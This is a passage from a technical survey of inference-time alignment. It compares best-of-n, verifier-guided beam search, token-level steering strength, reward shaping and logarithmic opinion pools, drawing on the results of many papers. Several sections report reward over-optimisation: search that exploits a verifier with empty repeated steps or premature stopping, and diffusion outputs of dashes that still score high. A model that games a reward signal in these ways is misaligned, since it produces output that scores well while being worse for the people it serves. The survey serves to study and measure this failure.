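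One possible reason is that much of what the log ratio rewards is length. Zhou and colleagues report that DPO raised Tulu's raw win rate from 5.38% to 8.10%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 9.03% to 9.46%. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the raw win rates in the four cases also fell. UltraRM and the tuned Tulu model were also trained on the same public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, so UltraRM may share some of the log ratio's errors, as the early sentiment judges shared errors with the classifiers used for steering.

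Reward models and the judge can disagree about selection among complete responses, as well as about token-level guidance. When Zhou and colleagues used the Tulu log ratio to choose the best of 16 responses from Llama 3 8B, UltraRM's average rose from 2.68 to 3.04 and Starling's score also improved, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 22.92% to 22.42%. Block selection with the same log ratio raised the win rate to 25.96%.

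Token-level guidance with the prefix scorer gave the most erratic results. At a strength of 1, it barely changed the reward models' scores for the two Llama models, but UltraRM's average fell from 2.05 to −8.01 for Mistral 7B and from 1.89 to −3.58 for Mixtral. A drop this large suggests degenerate text and over-steering, although confirming this would require the prefix scorer's own averages. Liu and colleagues left these results out of their main chart because they were so weak. They had chosen the strengths on Llama-2-7b-chat and applied them unchanged to the other models, but the strength chosen for this scorer did not transfer well to Mistral 7B or Mixtral.

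## Search over reasoning steps with a learned verifier

Testing for over-optimisation on summaries or advice requires a judge, which has its own flaws. Maths problems with known answers avoid this because software can compare the answers. Correctness is then the gold score, and the proxy score comes from a verifier, a model that estimates whether all or part of a solution is right. A solution can still reach the right number through faulty reasoning, but the check isn't biased towards long or confident answers, as reward models and AI judges often are.

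### Keeping and discarding unfinished solutions

Researchers mostly use two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model (OVM) is a prefix scorer that estimates the probability that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for individual steps.

Step-level beam search works like chunk-level beam search, except that each block is one reasoning step, often a single line, and the verifier supplies the scores. Repeated sampling generates complete solutions independently, and becomes best-of-n only if a verifier then chooses one of them.

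Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One solution starts by pairing 1 with 100, and another starts by adding 1, 2 and 3 in turn. If the verifier scores the pairing step 0.4 and the running sum 0.7, a search that keeps only the higher-scoring path discards the pairing method, and the base model probably makes a mistake in the next 97 additions. Best-of-n would have scored the pairing solution only after it reached 5,050.

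The search can discard the right path at any step. If the verifier keeps that path 95% of the time at each step, the path survives ten steps with probability 60% and twenty steps with probability 36%. A wider beam makes losing it less likely because the path only has to rank among the best few.

Verifier errors can also build up when the sampler picks steps in proportion to their scores and discards nothing outright. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues describe a model that writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where the target distribution is uniform over strings without *c*. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a small factor. If it overrates them by 10%, each letter is an *a* with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then about 0.19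 for 100 letters and 0.55 for 1,000.

Their remedy, VGB, sometimes erases the latest step and tries again, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the verifier. In the long run, the finished responses follow the target distribution even if the scores for unfinished text are somewhat wrong. VGB doesn't protect against errors in the scores for finished text, because those errors are part of the target distribution.

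### Beam search and best-of-n on competition problems

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-n, using Google's PaLM 2-S* to solve 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. A process reward model (PRM) trained on public human labels for GPT-4's solutions was easy to exploit even with best-of-n, perhaps because PaLM's solutions differed from GPT-4's. The researchers therefore trained another PRM on PaLM's own solutions. They had PaLM finish each partial solution several times and used the results to estimate how promising each step was.

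With a budget of N, the search sampled N first steps, kept the best N/M, continued each in M ways and repeated this for up to 40 rounds. It ended with N candidate solutions, as best-of-n does. Both methods then summed the verifier's scores across solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. The verifier's scores still determined the final choice, but this rule applies less selection pressure than ordinary best-of-n because several solutions that agree can outweigh one overrated solution.

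Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often became the less accurate of the two. Lookahead search, which generates up to three further steps before scoring a candidate, generally did worst at the same budget, with those extra steps counted towards the budget.

The result also depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often PaLM solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, more beam search lowered accuracy, while accuracy with best-of-n did not decline. Beam search was consistently better on the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest. The researchers suggest that the verifier judges easy problems well, so further search mostly exploits its remaining errors. On harder problems, the base model rarely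 finds the answer on its own, so guidance helps.

Some of the solutions found by search exploited the verifier by ending in repetitive steps that added nothing, or by stopping after only one or two steps. Together with the falling accuracy, these solutions are good evidence of over-optimisation, although a rising average verifier score would make the evidence more conclusive.

Beam search and best-of-n can apply different amounts of optimisation pressure at the same budget. With N = M = 4, beam search is ordinary block selection, which adds at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence per step, or 6.4 nats over ten steps. The bound for ordinary best-of-256 is 4.5 nats, so the smallest beam search may have moved further from the base model than the largest best-of-n, and it helped at that budget. With M fixed at 4, a quarter of the candidates always survive, so a larger budget doesn't make each round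 more selective. It does let different openings compete. If the verifier badly overrates one of the 64 survivors at N = 256 and the continuations inherit the error, that survivor's descendants can take all 64 places within three rounds.

### Coverage is a different test

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search fell furthest behind repeated sampling on hard problems. This seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, but Yu, Li and Wang scored both methods by a different measure, coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. No verifier chose among the finished solutions, so their repeated sampling was not best-of-n.

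If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 32 attempts include a correct solution 81% of the time, but one picked at random from the 32 is still correct only 5% of the time. The 81% figure is the coverage, which is the right measure when an exact checker is available, as in formal theorem proving. Otherwise it is an upper limit on what best-of-n could achieve.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K or MATH and tested them with both OVMs and PRMs. They compared a search that kept b paths and sampled eight continuations of each with repeated sampling of b independent solutions. Search generated roughly eight times as much text but still did worse at larger values of b. With a PRM on GSM8K, search was more than 20 percentage points ahead at b = 1, behind at b = 16 and about 5 points behind at b = 32. With an OVM on MATH, repeated sampling overtook search at b =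 4 and led by about 20 points at b = 32.

The next table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, 1 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| PRM, 1 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
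| OVM, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

With one solution, coverage equals accuracy, and search helps most on problems of medium difficulty, much as Snell and colleagues found. With 32 solutions, repeated sampling benefits from rare successes on hard problems, while the surviving search paths often share their first steps and can fail together. Best-of-n would keep only part of that advantage, because its verifier would have to identify the rare successes.

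In this part of the study, the coverage of search kept rising, though more slowly, so the result does not show over-optimisation. A second test, in which the researchers kept eight paths and increased the number of candidates, comes closer. More candidates make each selection stricter, and coverage on MATH did not improve and sometimes fell. The researchers also examined the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a workable first step among them, but the verifier's chance of keeping one barely rose and in some cases dropped.

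Pruning explains most of the failures. Between 77% and 89% of the failed OVM searches had produced at least one workable path and then discarded all such paths. The standard for "workable" is lenient, since a path qualified if at least one of 4 test completions on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, reached the right answer.

Yu, Li and Wang also tried choosing the survivors by the soft best-of-n rule. On MATH, their softest setting kept a workable path 6.1 points more often than strict ranking did. An OVM's scores are roughly probabilities, so at that setting a candidate scored 1 has only about 11% more weight than one scored 0. Nearly random selection thus beat taking the verifier's top eight, perhaps because the top eight tended to share the same mistake. The test covered only individual selection rounds, so it doesn't show how many more problems the full search would solve.

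### Newer verifiers and stronger generators

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a test that included a final choice. The test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its associated PRM on 23 sets of maths problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy. The better of two beam searches, with four beams and six continuations of each, averaged 71.9%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Search also generated considerably more text.

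At least one of the eight complete solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so a perfect verifier would have raised best-of-8 accuracy by about 7 points. A search that always took the highest-scoring next step did slightly but significantly worse than best-of-8. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not help, as accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%.

The PRM's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier judges early steps poorly. Some decline is unavoidable, however. If V is the exact probability of success given the text so far, its correlation with the outcome is

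√(Var(V) / Var(outcome)),

and the variance of V can only grow as more of the solution is known. A perfect verifier would therefore also look worse at early steps, and part of the risk in early pruning comes from how little an opening reveals.

The generator is one likely reason that search brought no gain at a budget where Snell and colleagues had found one. Qwen solved most of these problems, which makes them comparable to the easier groups in the earlier study. Chen, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* when they varied the number of steps between checks. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B did best when the verifier checked every step, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with a check every three steps. That setting gave Qwen about 88% accuracy, whereas checking every step gave 87.5% and used four times the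 compute.

Less frequent checks also became more competitive as the budget grew, which agrees with Snell and colleagues and with Mudgal and colleagues' better results for longer blocks. Difficulty alone does not determine whether frequent checks help, because on AIME, a much harder competition, all the generators tended to do better with less frequent checks at medium and high budgets. The verifier may have been less reliable on the AIME problems.

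Better verifiers can make stricter selection safer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares verifiers in a beam search that keeps four paths and samples between 4 and 12 continuations of each, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the solutions. The paper's own verifier had its clearest advantage at the higher numbers of continuations. With 12, its 4-billion-parameter version beat an OVM by 4.9% on both MATH-500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese university-entrance problems. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse and was less stable as the number of continuations changed. This comparison doesn't show whether search with the best verifier would beat best-of-n.

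The strongest theoretical case for search is for long solutions. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, study a version of beam search that ranks unfinished solutions by the base model's own probabilities, drops improbable candidates and uses a reward model only at the end. The number of samples their guarantee requires grows polynomially with solution length, whereas guarantees for best-of-n can involve a quantity that grows exponentially.

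The proof depends on the strong condition that, for some κ > 0, the first t tokens of the correct solution are at least exp(κt) times as probable as any other t tokens. Applied to two openings that differ only in the last token, this means that the correct next token is always the most probable one, so taking the most probable token each time would solve the problem. The theorem is therefore of little use for problems where the right step is unusual. He and colleagues also show that without the condition, a search with one beam can discard the right solution however many samples it takes.

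### Revising segments instead of choosing among answers

MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions also have checkable answers, so they extend the test beyond maths. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang used MMLU-Pro for the comparison of best-of-n and segment revision described earlier. They call their method GGRO.

GGRO lets the base model write its most probable tokens until its uncertainty about the next token is high, which marks the end of a segment. GGRO then uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which other opening token would increase the segment's reward. It inserts that token, and the base model rewrites the rest of the segment. After generating up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward and starts the next segment. The printed formula for selecting the opening token would favour tokens that lower the reward.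 This is probably a sign error, since the rewards of the candidate segments rose in the experiments.

In that comparison, GGRO's accuracy rose throughout. The accuracy of best-of-n eventually fell while its reward kept rising, much as in the GSM8K curves of the caution study.

Lin and Zhang argue that GGRO's accuracy doesn't decline because it considers few candidates and so is exposed to fewer extreme scoring errors. A simpler explanation is that GGRO never pushed the reward high enough for the decline to begin. The curves don't show which explanation is right, because they compare the methods at equal running time. Comparing accuracy at equal reward would be more informative, for instance by increasing the number of GGRO revisions until its reward matched best-of-48's. KL divergence would not help much, because GGRO's output is almost deterministic and would be far from the base model's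 distribution even without a reward.

The other results below are accuracies on MMLU-Pro, in per cent. All the guided methods used the same reward model for a given base model.

| Method | Text per decision | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | None | 44.1 | 39.5 |
| ARGS | One token | 51.4 | 37.3 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 30 tokens | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Best-of-64 | Complete response | 52.5 | 44.2 |
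| GGRO | Segment of varying length | 54.0 | 44.6 |

Chunk-level beam search also works on short segments, but it considered up to 36 candidates per round and did no better than best-of-64 with either base model, so working on short segments is not enough to produce GGRO's results. Gradients also explain little of those results on this benchmark. When Lin and Zhang sampled the candidate segments from the base model instead of using gradients, accuracy with the 8B model was 52.9%, about two fewer correct answers out of 210 than with GGRO.

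One result counts slightly against the simpler explanation. On 50 of the questions, gradient guidance produced segments with higher rewards than ordinary sampling, and the ablation found no loss of accuracy from using it, so more reward did no visible harm within that range. But with 210 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so small effects in either direction could be missed. Lower pressure is enough to account for the published curves.

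The table also gives one of the few comparisons of token-level, block-level and complete-response selection under the same reward model. For the 3B model, which had the weaker reward model, accuracy rises as each decision covers more text, and token-level guidance is worse than no guidance. For the 8B model, the three methods are within 1.3 points. Each method was tested at only one setting, and the reward models were trained on complete responses, so the low token-level result may reflect poor scoring of unfinished text rather than over-optimisation setting in earlier.

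## How strongly the score is applied

Most of the comparisons so far tested each method at only one or a few settings. Increasing the setting means something different at each level of control, and the same change to the scores can greatly change token-level guidance without affecting best-of-n.

### What the setting does at each level

In token-level guidance, the strength λ multiplies every score before the software turns the scores into probabilities, so the size of the scores matters as much as λ does. For example, if the three words that might follow "The film was" have scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, multiplying those scores by ten gives 1, 5 and 9. At λ = 2, this raises the probability of "superb" from 0.46 to more than 0.999.

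Best-of-n and hard block selection use only the order of the candidates' scores, so multiplying every score by ten, or making any other change that keeps the order, doesn't change which candidate is selected. In soft best-of-n, the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the scores, as it does for tokens, but the pool size still limits that effect, because no response can become more than n times as likely as under the base model.

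Under the usual training loss, the gap between two responses' reward scores gives the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one, which is 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. Two reward models can rank every response identically but have different gaps between scores, so a steering strength that is mild with one can be extreme with the other.

Many token-level systems also decode greedily, taking the token with the largest log p_base(z) + λV(z) instead of sampling. The choice of any single token then changes abruptly as λ increases. In the example with the original scores, the software writes "slow" when λ is below about 1.15 and "superb" when it is above. Other tokens in the response change at other values of λ, so the text as a whole changes more gradually.

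### Turning up ARGS

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of ARGS, a token-level method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. They used Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding to answer 1,000 prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. GPT-4 then compared 300 of the answers at each strength with unguided ones.

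At a strength of 0.5 there was no sign of over-optimisation. At higher strengths the average reward kept rising, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the unguided answer rose above 60%. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is just under 3 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the result. This is the clearest case of over-optimisation by token-level guidance described so far, because raising a single setting increased the reward while making the answers worse in GPT-4's judgement.

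If the researchers had chosen the guidance strength by average reward, as Khanov and colleagues did, they would have picked the strongest guidance, which GPT-4 judged worse than no guidance.

Wang and colleagues repeated the sweep with each token's score capped at either 5 or 2. Both caps lowered the average reward but gave better win-or-tie rates than uncapped guidance at the higher strengths. The over-optimisation disappeared with the cap at 2.

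A cap gives all candidates that score at or above it the same score. If the developer caps the film-review scores at 0.5, "fine" and "superb" tie, and their relative probability depends only on the base model. At λ = 8, the probability of "superb" is then 0.38 instead of 0.94, and it can't exceed 0.40 at any strength. In the main experiment with the same base model and prompts, unguided answers had an average reward of 2.76. A cap of 2 may therefore have given many candidates the same score, so that the reward model mostly ruled out bad tokens and had little influence over which acceptable token came next.

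The paper also proves that when all scores lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model is at most proportional to λB, so halving B offsets doubling λ. This result matches the experiment only loosely, because the caps limited only high scores, greedy decoding doesn't sample from the tilted distribution, and in token-level guidance a limit of this kind applies separately at each token.

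### Reshaping the scores

Wang and colleagues treat the developer's choice of scores as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer moves first by choosing which scores, each between 0 and B, to pass to the steering method. The steered model responds with the tilted distribution for those scores. The developer wants to maximise the average of the original reward r.

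The answer is a threshold. Raising the shaped score of one response slightly changes the average of r by an amount proportional to

p(y) · (r(y) − current average).

It is therefore best to push every response with above-average reward up to B and every response with below-average reward down to 0. The cut-off must equal the steered model's final average reward, which depends on the prompt. The software estimates the cut-off from about ten samples by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

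The solution is optimal for the reward model's score, which may not be what people want. In the ten-point film reviews, for example, the proxy overrates the rare empty ones. The table shows the optimal threshold applied to complete reviews.

| λB | Reviews above the cut-off | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Good and empty | 6.52 | 6.17 |
| 4 | Good and empty | 7.77 | 7.14 |
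| 5 | Empty only | 8.12 | 3.32 |
| 6 | Empty only | 9.07 | 2.65 |

Good reviews score 8. While the cut-off is below 8, they get the same boost as empty reviews and predominate because they are ten times as common. The gold score then reaches about 7.3, well above the 5.72 reached with raw scores at the best λ. Once λB passes about 4.9, the average proxy score exceeds 8, good reviews fall below the cut-off and quality collapses, with no sign of the change in the proxy score.

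For their experiments, Wang and colleagues mostly used a softer version,

shaped score = B · σ(a · (r − m)),

where m is the estimated cut-off and the developer chooses a, which controls how sharply the score rises around it. With a small B, a sharper rise kept improving the average reward. With a large B, the average first improved and then fell.

They added the shaping to ARGS and to token-level guidance with a trained prefix scorer. The tests used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B on the earlier prompts and on questions in the style of Reddit posts. The last column shows how often GPT-4 judged that shaped guidance beat or tied with ordinary guidance.

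| Base model and prompts | Scorer | Reward, no guidance | Reward, ordinary guidance | Reward, shaped | Win or tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, helpful and harmless | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7 |
| Qwen, helpful and harmless | Prefix scorer | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0 |
| Qwen, Reddit-style | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3 |
| Qwen, Reddit-style | Prefix scorer | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0 |
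| Llama, helpful and harmless | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3 |
| Llama, Reddit-style | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7 |

Ties count in favour of the shaped method, so it would score above 50% even against an equally good method. Even so, the judge's ratings agree with the rewards in all six rows. In three further tests, one reward model was used for steering and a different one for measuring the result. Shaping scored higher each time, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. The smallest gain came from a pair of reward models that ranked answers to the same prompt differently in 40% of comparisons. Both gave the top score to the same answer out of ten for only one prompt in five.

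These tests don't show that shaping widens the range of safe strengths, because every method in a row used the same strength. The researchers chose it by sweeping the strength of ordinary guidance and stopping before it went wrong. The cap experiment is better evidence on range. The paper later dismisses simple capping because it gave lower average rewards than shaping, even though the caps in the sweep had lowered the reward and improved the judge's ratings.

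The table has no prefix-scorer rows for Llama because that scorer gave little or no improvement over the unguided model. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one reward model, even low strengths over-steered Llama, and the average reward fell quickly. With another reward model, the best strength gained 0.06 points, and doubling the training data didn't help. ARGS improved the same base model by about two points on the same kind of prompts, so the way a system scores unfinished text can leave it with no useful range of strengths.

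### A separate strength for every token

A cap leaves the strength itself fixed. Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TARo*, instead let a small network choose it at each token. They steer with an autoregressive reward model of the kind that Xu and colleagues introduced, here trained to prefer correct steps in maths solutions. The software mixes the two models' raw outputs for the next token, which amounts to

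p(z) ∝ p_base(z)^(1−α) · q(z)^α,

where q is the reward model's distribution. At α = 0 the base model writes alone, at α = 1 the reward model does, and α = 0.5 weights them equally.

The network, or router, reads both models' outputs and returns a value of α between 0 and 1. It is trained on 2,000 examples, half maths and half general instructions, to maximise the probability of each next token in the reference answer. This training does not aim to raise the reward, so how strongly the score is applied depends on a signal other than the score itself. That should make the score harder to exploit.

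The results cover MATH-500, the clinical exam questions of MedXpertQA, and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Strength | MATH-500 | MedXpertQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No guidance | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed, α = 0.5 | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Router | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | No guidance | 60.8 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
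| Qwen 2.5 3B | Fixed, α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Router | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 |

With Llama, the same scorer at the same fixed strength added 17 points in maths but lowered the win rate on general instructions by more than 6 points. With Qwen, it made results worse on all three tasks. A strength that is safe for one task and model can therefore be too much for another. In the paper's wider sweep of fixed values, the best value also varied between tasks and model families.

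The case for the router is weaker. The table compares it with only one constant, and for Qwen on general instructions a constant of zero, meaning no guidance, would have done 12 points better. Qwen's 64.8% in maths comes from the best of five router designs that Rai and colleagues tried on that benchmark. The other four scored between 59.8% and 61.8%, about the same as no guidance. The clinical results are weak evidence, since the sample questions offer ten choices and guessing would score about 10%.

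Rai and colleagues argue that the strength has to vary within a response. For Llama, a router they trained to choose one α per prompt reached only 33.2% in maths, against 49.6% for a comparable router that chose α per token. But the fixed α of 0.5 reached 49.2%, so a prompt-level router could have nearly matched the per-token one by always choosing 0.5. The comparison probably shows that the prompt-level router was hard to train. That router also had the better win rate on general instructions, 22.1% against 18.7%.

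Transfer to larger models worked better. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B did better on maths with the routers and reward models, which were not retrained, than with no guidance or the fixed strength. The gains on the clinical questions were smaller. The router can be used across model sizes because models in the same family share a vocabulary, so its inputs keep the same form. None of these experiments tracked the reward model's own score, so they show that guidance can do harm, but not whether over-optimisation or over-steering was the cause.

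### Gradient guidance in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from noise or a row of blanks and refine all positions together over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. Software can steer them by calculating the reward's gradient, which is the direction in which the predicted words would have to change to raise the reward, and moving the predictions in that direction. Each adjustment can affect the whole unfinished response, so the method doesn't clearly count as steering by token, by block or by complete response. It depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying the reward by ten multiplies its gradient by ten.

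*TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) adapted Mistral 7B into a diffusion language model that typically generates text in 100 refinement steps. At every step, the reward gradient was added with a weight η. On AlpacaEval, η = 0.25 improved the result by about 3 points over no guidance. Somewhat higher weights still helped a little. At much higher weights, the output consisted mostly of dashes, yet the reward stayed high.

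This is over-optimisation, even though the text became incoherent as it does in over-steering. The way the gradient reaches the reward model may contribute. Before the language model selects a word, the reward model receives a weighted average of the numerical representations of many words, which is unlike any input in its training data.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that problem in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*. Where the language model is confident, their method passes the average to the reward model, because the average is already close to a real word. Where the language model is uncertain, the method relies more on a word sampled from the predictions. The sampled word is a valid input for the reward model, but using it makes the gradient less accurate. The weight on the sampled word is the entropy of the prediction, a measure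 of its uncertainty, divided by the largest possible entropy.

Here the strength depends partly on M, the number of gradient updates before the model fixes its next few words. On two of three sets of prompts, raising M from one to three or four improved both the reward and the ratings of an outside judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, but both began to decline after that. On the third set, the reward kept rising up to about five updates, while the judge's ratings collapsed beyond four. Because the reward also fell on the first two sets, the failure there was at least partly over-steering, whereas the third set looks more like over-optimisation.

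Tejaswi and colleagues also compared best-of-4 selection with and without guidance at M = 3 on the 7-billion-parameter diffusion model Dream. At the higher of two sampling temperatures, guidance raised the average reward of the selected responses from 2.99 to 3.91 on one set of prompts, and the judge's rating from 4.15 to 4.25. On another set, the reward rose from 5.11 to 5.70, but the rating only from 4.02 to 4.04. This comparison measures what gradients add to selection, although the guided version also needs more computation.

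### How much room there is for error

The useful range in these experiments was often narrow. ARGS was safe at a strength of 0.5 but worse than no guidance by a strength of 2. The judge's ratings of the entropy-aware method collapsed within a couple of updates past its best setting. The range was wider for TESS 2, where weights somewhat above the best one still helped. These numbers don't carry over to other systems, because the strengths depend on the scale of each reward model and the number of updates depends on the size of each update.

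Best-of-n appears more forgiving partly because the methods' settings are on different scales. Doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats to the KL divergence, while doubling the number of candidates per block can add that much for every block, or 5.5 nats for a response of eight blocks. For a tilted distribution with small λ, the divergence grows roughly with λ², so doubling λ roughly quadruples it. A developer who sets the value twice too high can therefore over-optimise much more with λ than with n, even if over-optimisation would start at the same divergence for both methods.

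None of these four studies measures the safe range for tokens, blocks and complete responses against a single gold score. The ARGS sweep comes closest to a usable design. Someone could extend it by using the same reward model to select blocks and complete responses from Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of candidates in each case, and having the same judge compare the answers with unguided ones.

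## How several scores are weighted against each other

Guidance strength controls how strongly a single score influences the text. Developers often use several scores at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and must then also choose the mixing weights, which set how much each score counts.

### Adding scores makes a pool of opinions

The usual method multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If every score is the log-probability that some model gives to a response y, the combined distribution is

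p(y) ∝ p₁(y)^w₁ · p₂(y)^w₂ · … · pₘ(y)^wₘ.

Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool and the models in it experts. A reward model can be treated as an expert whose distribution is proportional to exp(r(y)). The exponentially tilted distribution is therefore a pool of two experts, the base model with weight 1 and the reward model with weight λ.

The table pools two language models that disagree about the word after "The film was".

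| Next word | Model A | Model B | Plain average | Pool, weights ½ and ½ | Pool, weights 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| fine | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| superb | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The pool favours "fine", the only word that is fairly likely under both models. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which analyses sums of this kind inside a language model, notes that no expert has an absolute veto. A word with a small product can still win if its competitors' products are smaller.

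Classical pools use weights that sum to one. The weights in the last two columns have the same ratio, but the larger weights make the distribution much sharper. The weights therefore set both the balance between experts and the overall strength. If the software keeps the block or complete response with the highest weighted sum, only the balance matters.

As with a single score, applying the pool to each token generally gives a different result from applying it to complete responses. *PoEM* (2026), which steers a base model with the weighted log ratios of several other models, notes this and treats the token-level version as an approximation. Suppose two models each give "slow" and "superb" a probability of 0.50 as the next word. After "slow", both complete the review identically. After "superb", there are two possible endings, and one model gives the first a probability of 0.90 while the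 other gives it 0.10. With weights of ½, the pool over complete reviews gives "slow" a probability of 0.63, because the models assign different probabilities to the endings after "superb". The token-level pool gives "slow" 0.50 because it uses only the next-word probabilities, which are the same in both models.

### Unknown weights and faulty scores

A system can be robust to a poor choice of weights without being robust to errors in the scores. Suppose a developer scores film reviews for warmth and informativeness. Review A gets 9 for warmth and 3 for informativeness, and review B gets 6 for both. With equal weights, both reviews average 6. A developer who doesn't know what readers value can choose B, because its average stays at 6 whatever the weights, while A's could be as low as 3.

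That choice can be wrong if the scores are wrong. If B only lists the cast and deserves 1 for informativeness, its true worst score is below A's. Comparing the two reviews under every possible pair of weights would not reveal this mistake. Protecting against scoring errors requires other information, such as gold scores for some examples or scorers that make different mistakes.

### Fitting the weights to gold scores

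*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses gold scores to choose the weights in a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP). The weights need not sum to one and may be negative, in which case a high score counts against a response.

To produce an answer, the base model generates n candidates and the software gives each a score s from every expert, with s₁ being the base model's own log-probability. It then draws one candidate with a probability proportional to

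exp(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ − s₁).

The final term is included because the base model has already influenced the result by generating the candidates. This is soft best-of-n with a weighted sum as the score.

Calibration needs a set of prompts with gold scores for the candidates. The software starts with every weight at one, calculates the average gold score the selection rule would achieve, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise that average. An optional penalty limits the size of the weights, because larger weights always appear better if the pool favours the right answer on every calibration prompt. HedgeTune uses gold scores in a similar way but adjusts only one setting.

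The first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered with a single letter, so the token-level and complete-response pools were identical and the researchers could calculate them exactly. They paired LLaVA with an artificial proxy that rewarded wrong answers at a chosen rate. They then fitted both weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others.

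LLaVA alone was 63.4% accurate when sampled and 66.1% accurate when it always gave its most probable letter. The fitted pool generally did better than either LLaVA or the proxy alone. When the researchers allowed only positive weights on the proxy, the pool's accuracy fell to about LLaVA's level as they made the proxy less accurate. When they also allowed negative weights, the pool's accuracy rose again once the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing on these questions.

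Bayes' rule explains the negative weights. Suppose a question has K options and the proxy gives one point to a single option, which is right with probability a and otherwise a random wrong one. If its errors are independent of the base model's, its ideal weight is

log(a(K − 1)/(1 − a)).

With four options, a proxy's weight is 3.3 at 90% accuracy, 0 at 25% and −1.1 at 10%. The last weight is negative because a proxy that is nearly always wrong is useful for ruling answers out.

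This test favours calibration. The artificial proxy erred at a fixed rate, whereas the errors that cause over-optimisation are often concentrated in rare, high-scoring responses. Each question also had at most five options, so there was no large pool from which to select such responses.

The second test used GSM8K and four small language models, with no reward model. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on the other 1,119. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers. The best-of-n column shows the most accurate of several rules that used either one model's score or the unweighted sum of all four.

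| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best-of-n | SLOP, drawn at random | SLOP, highest score | All SLOP weights set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
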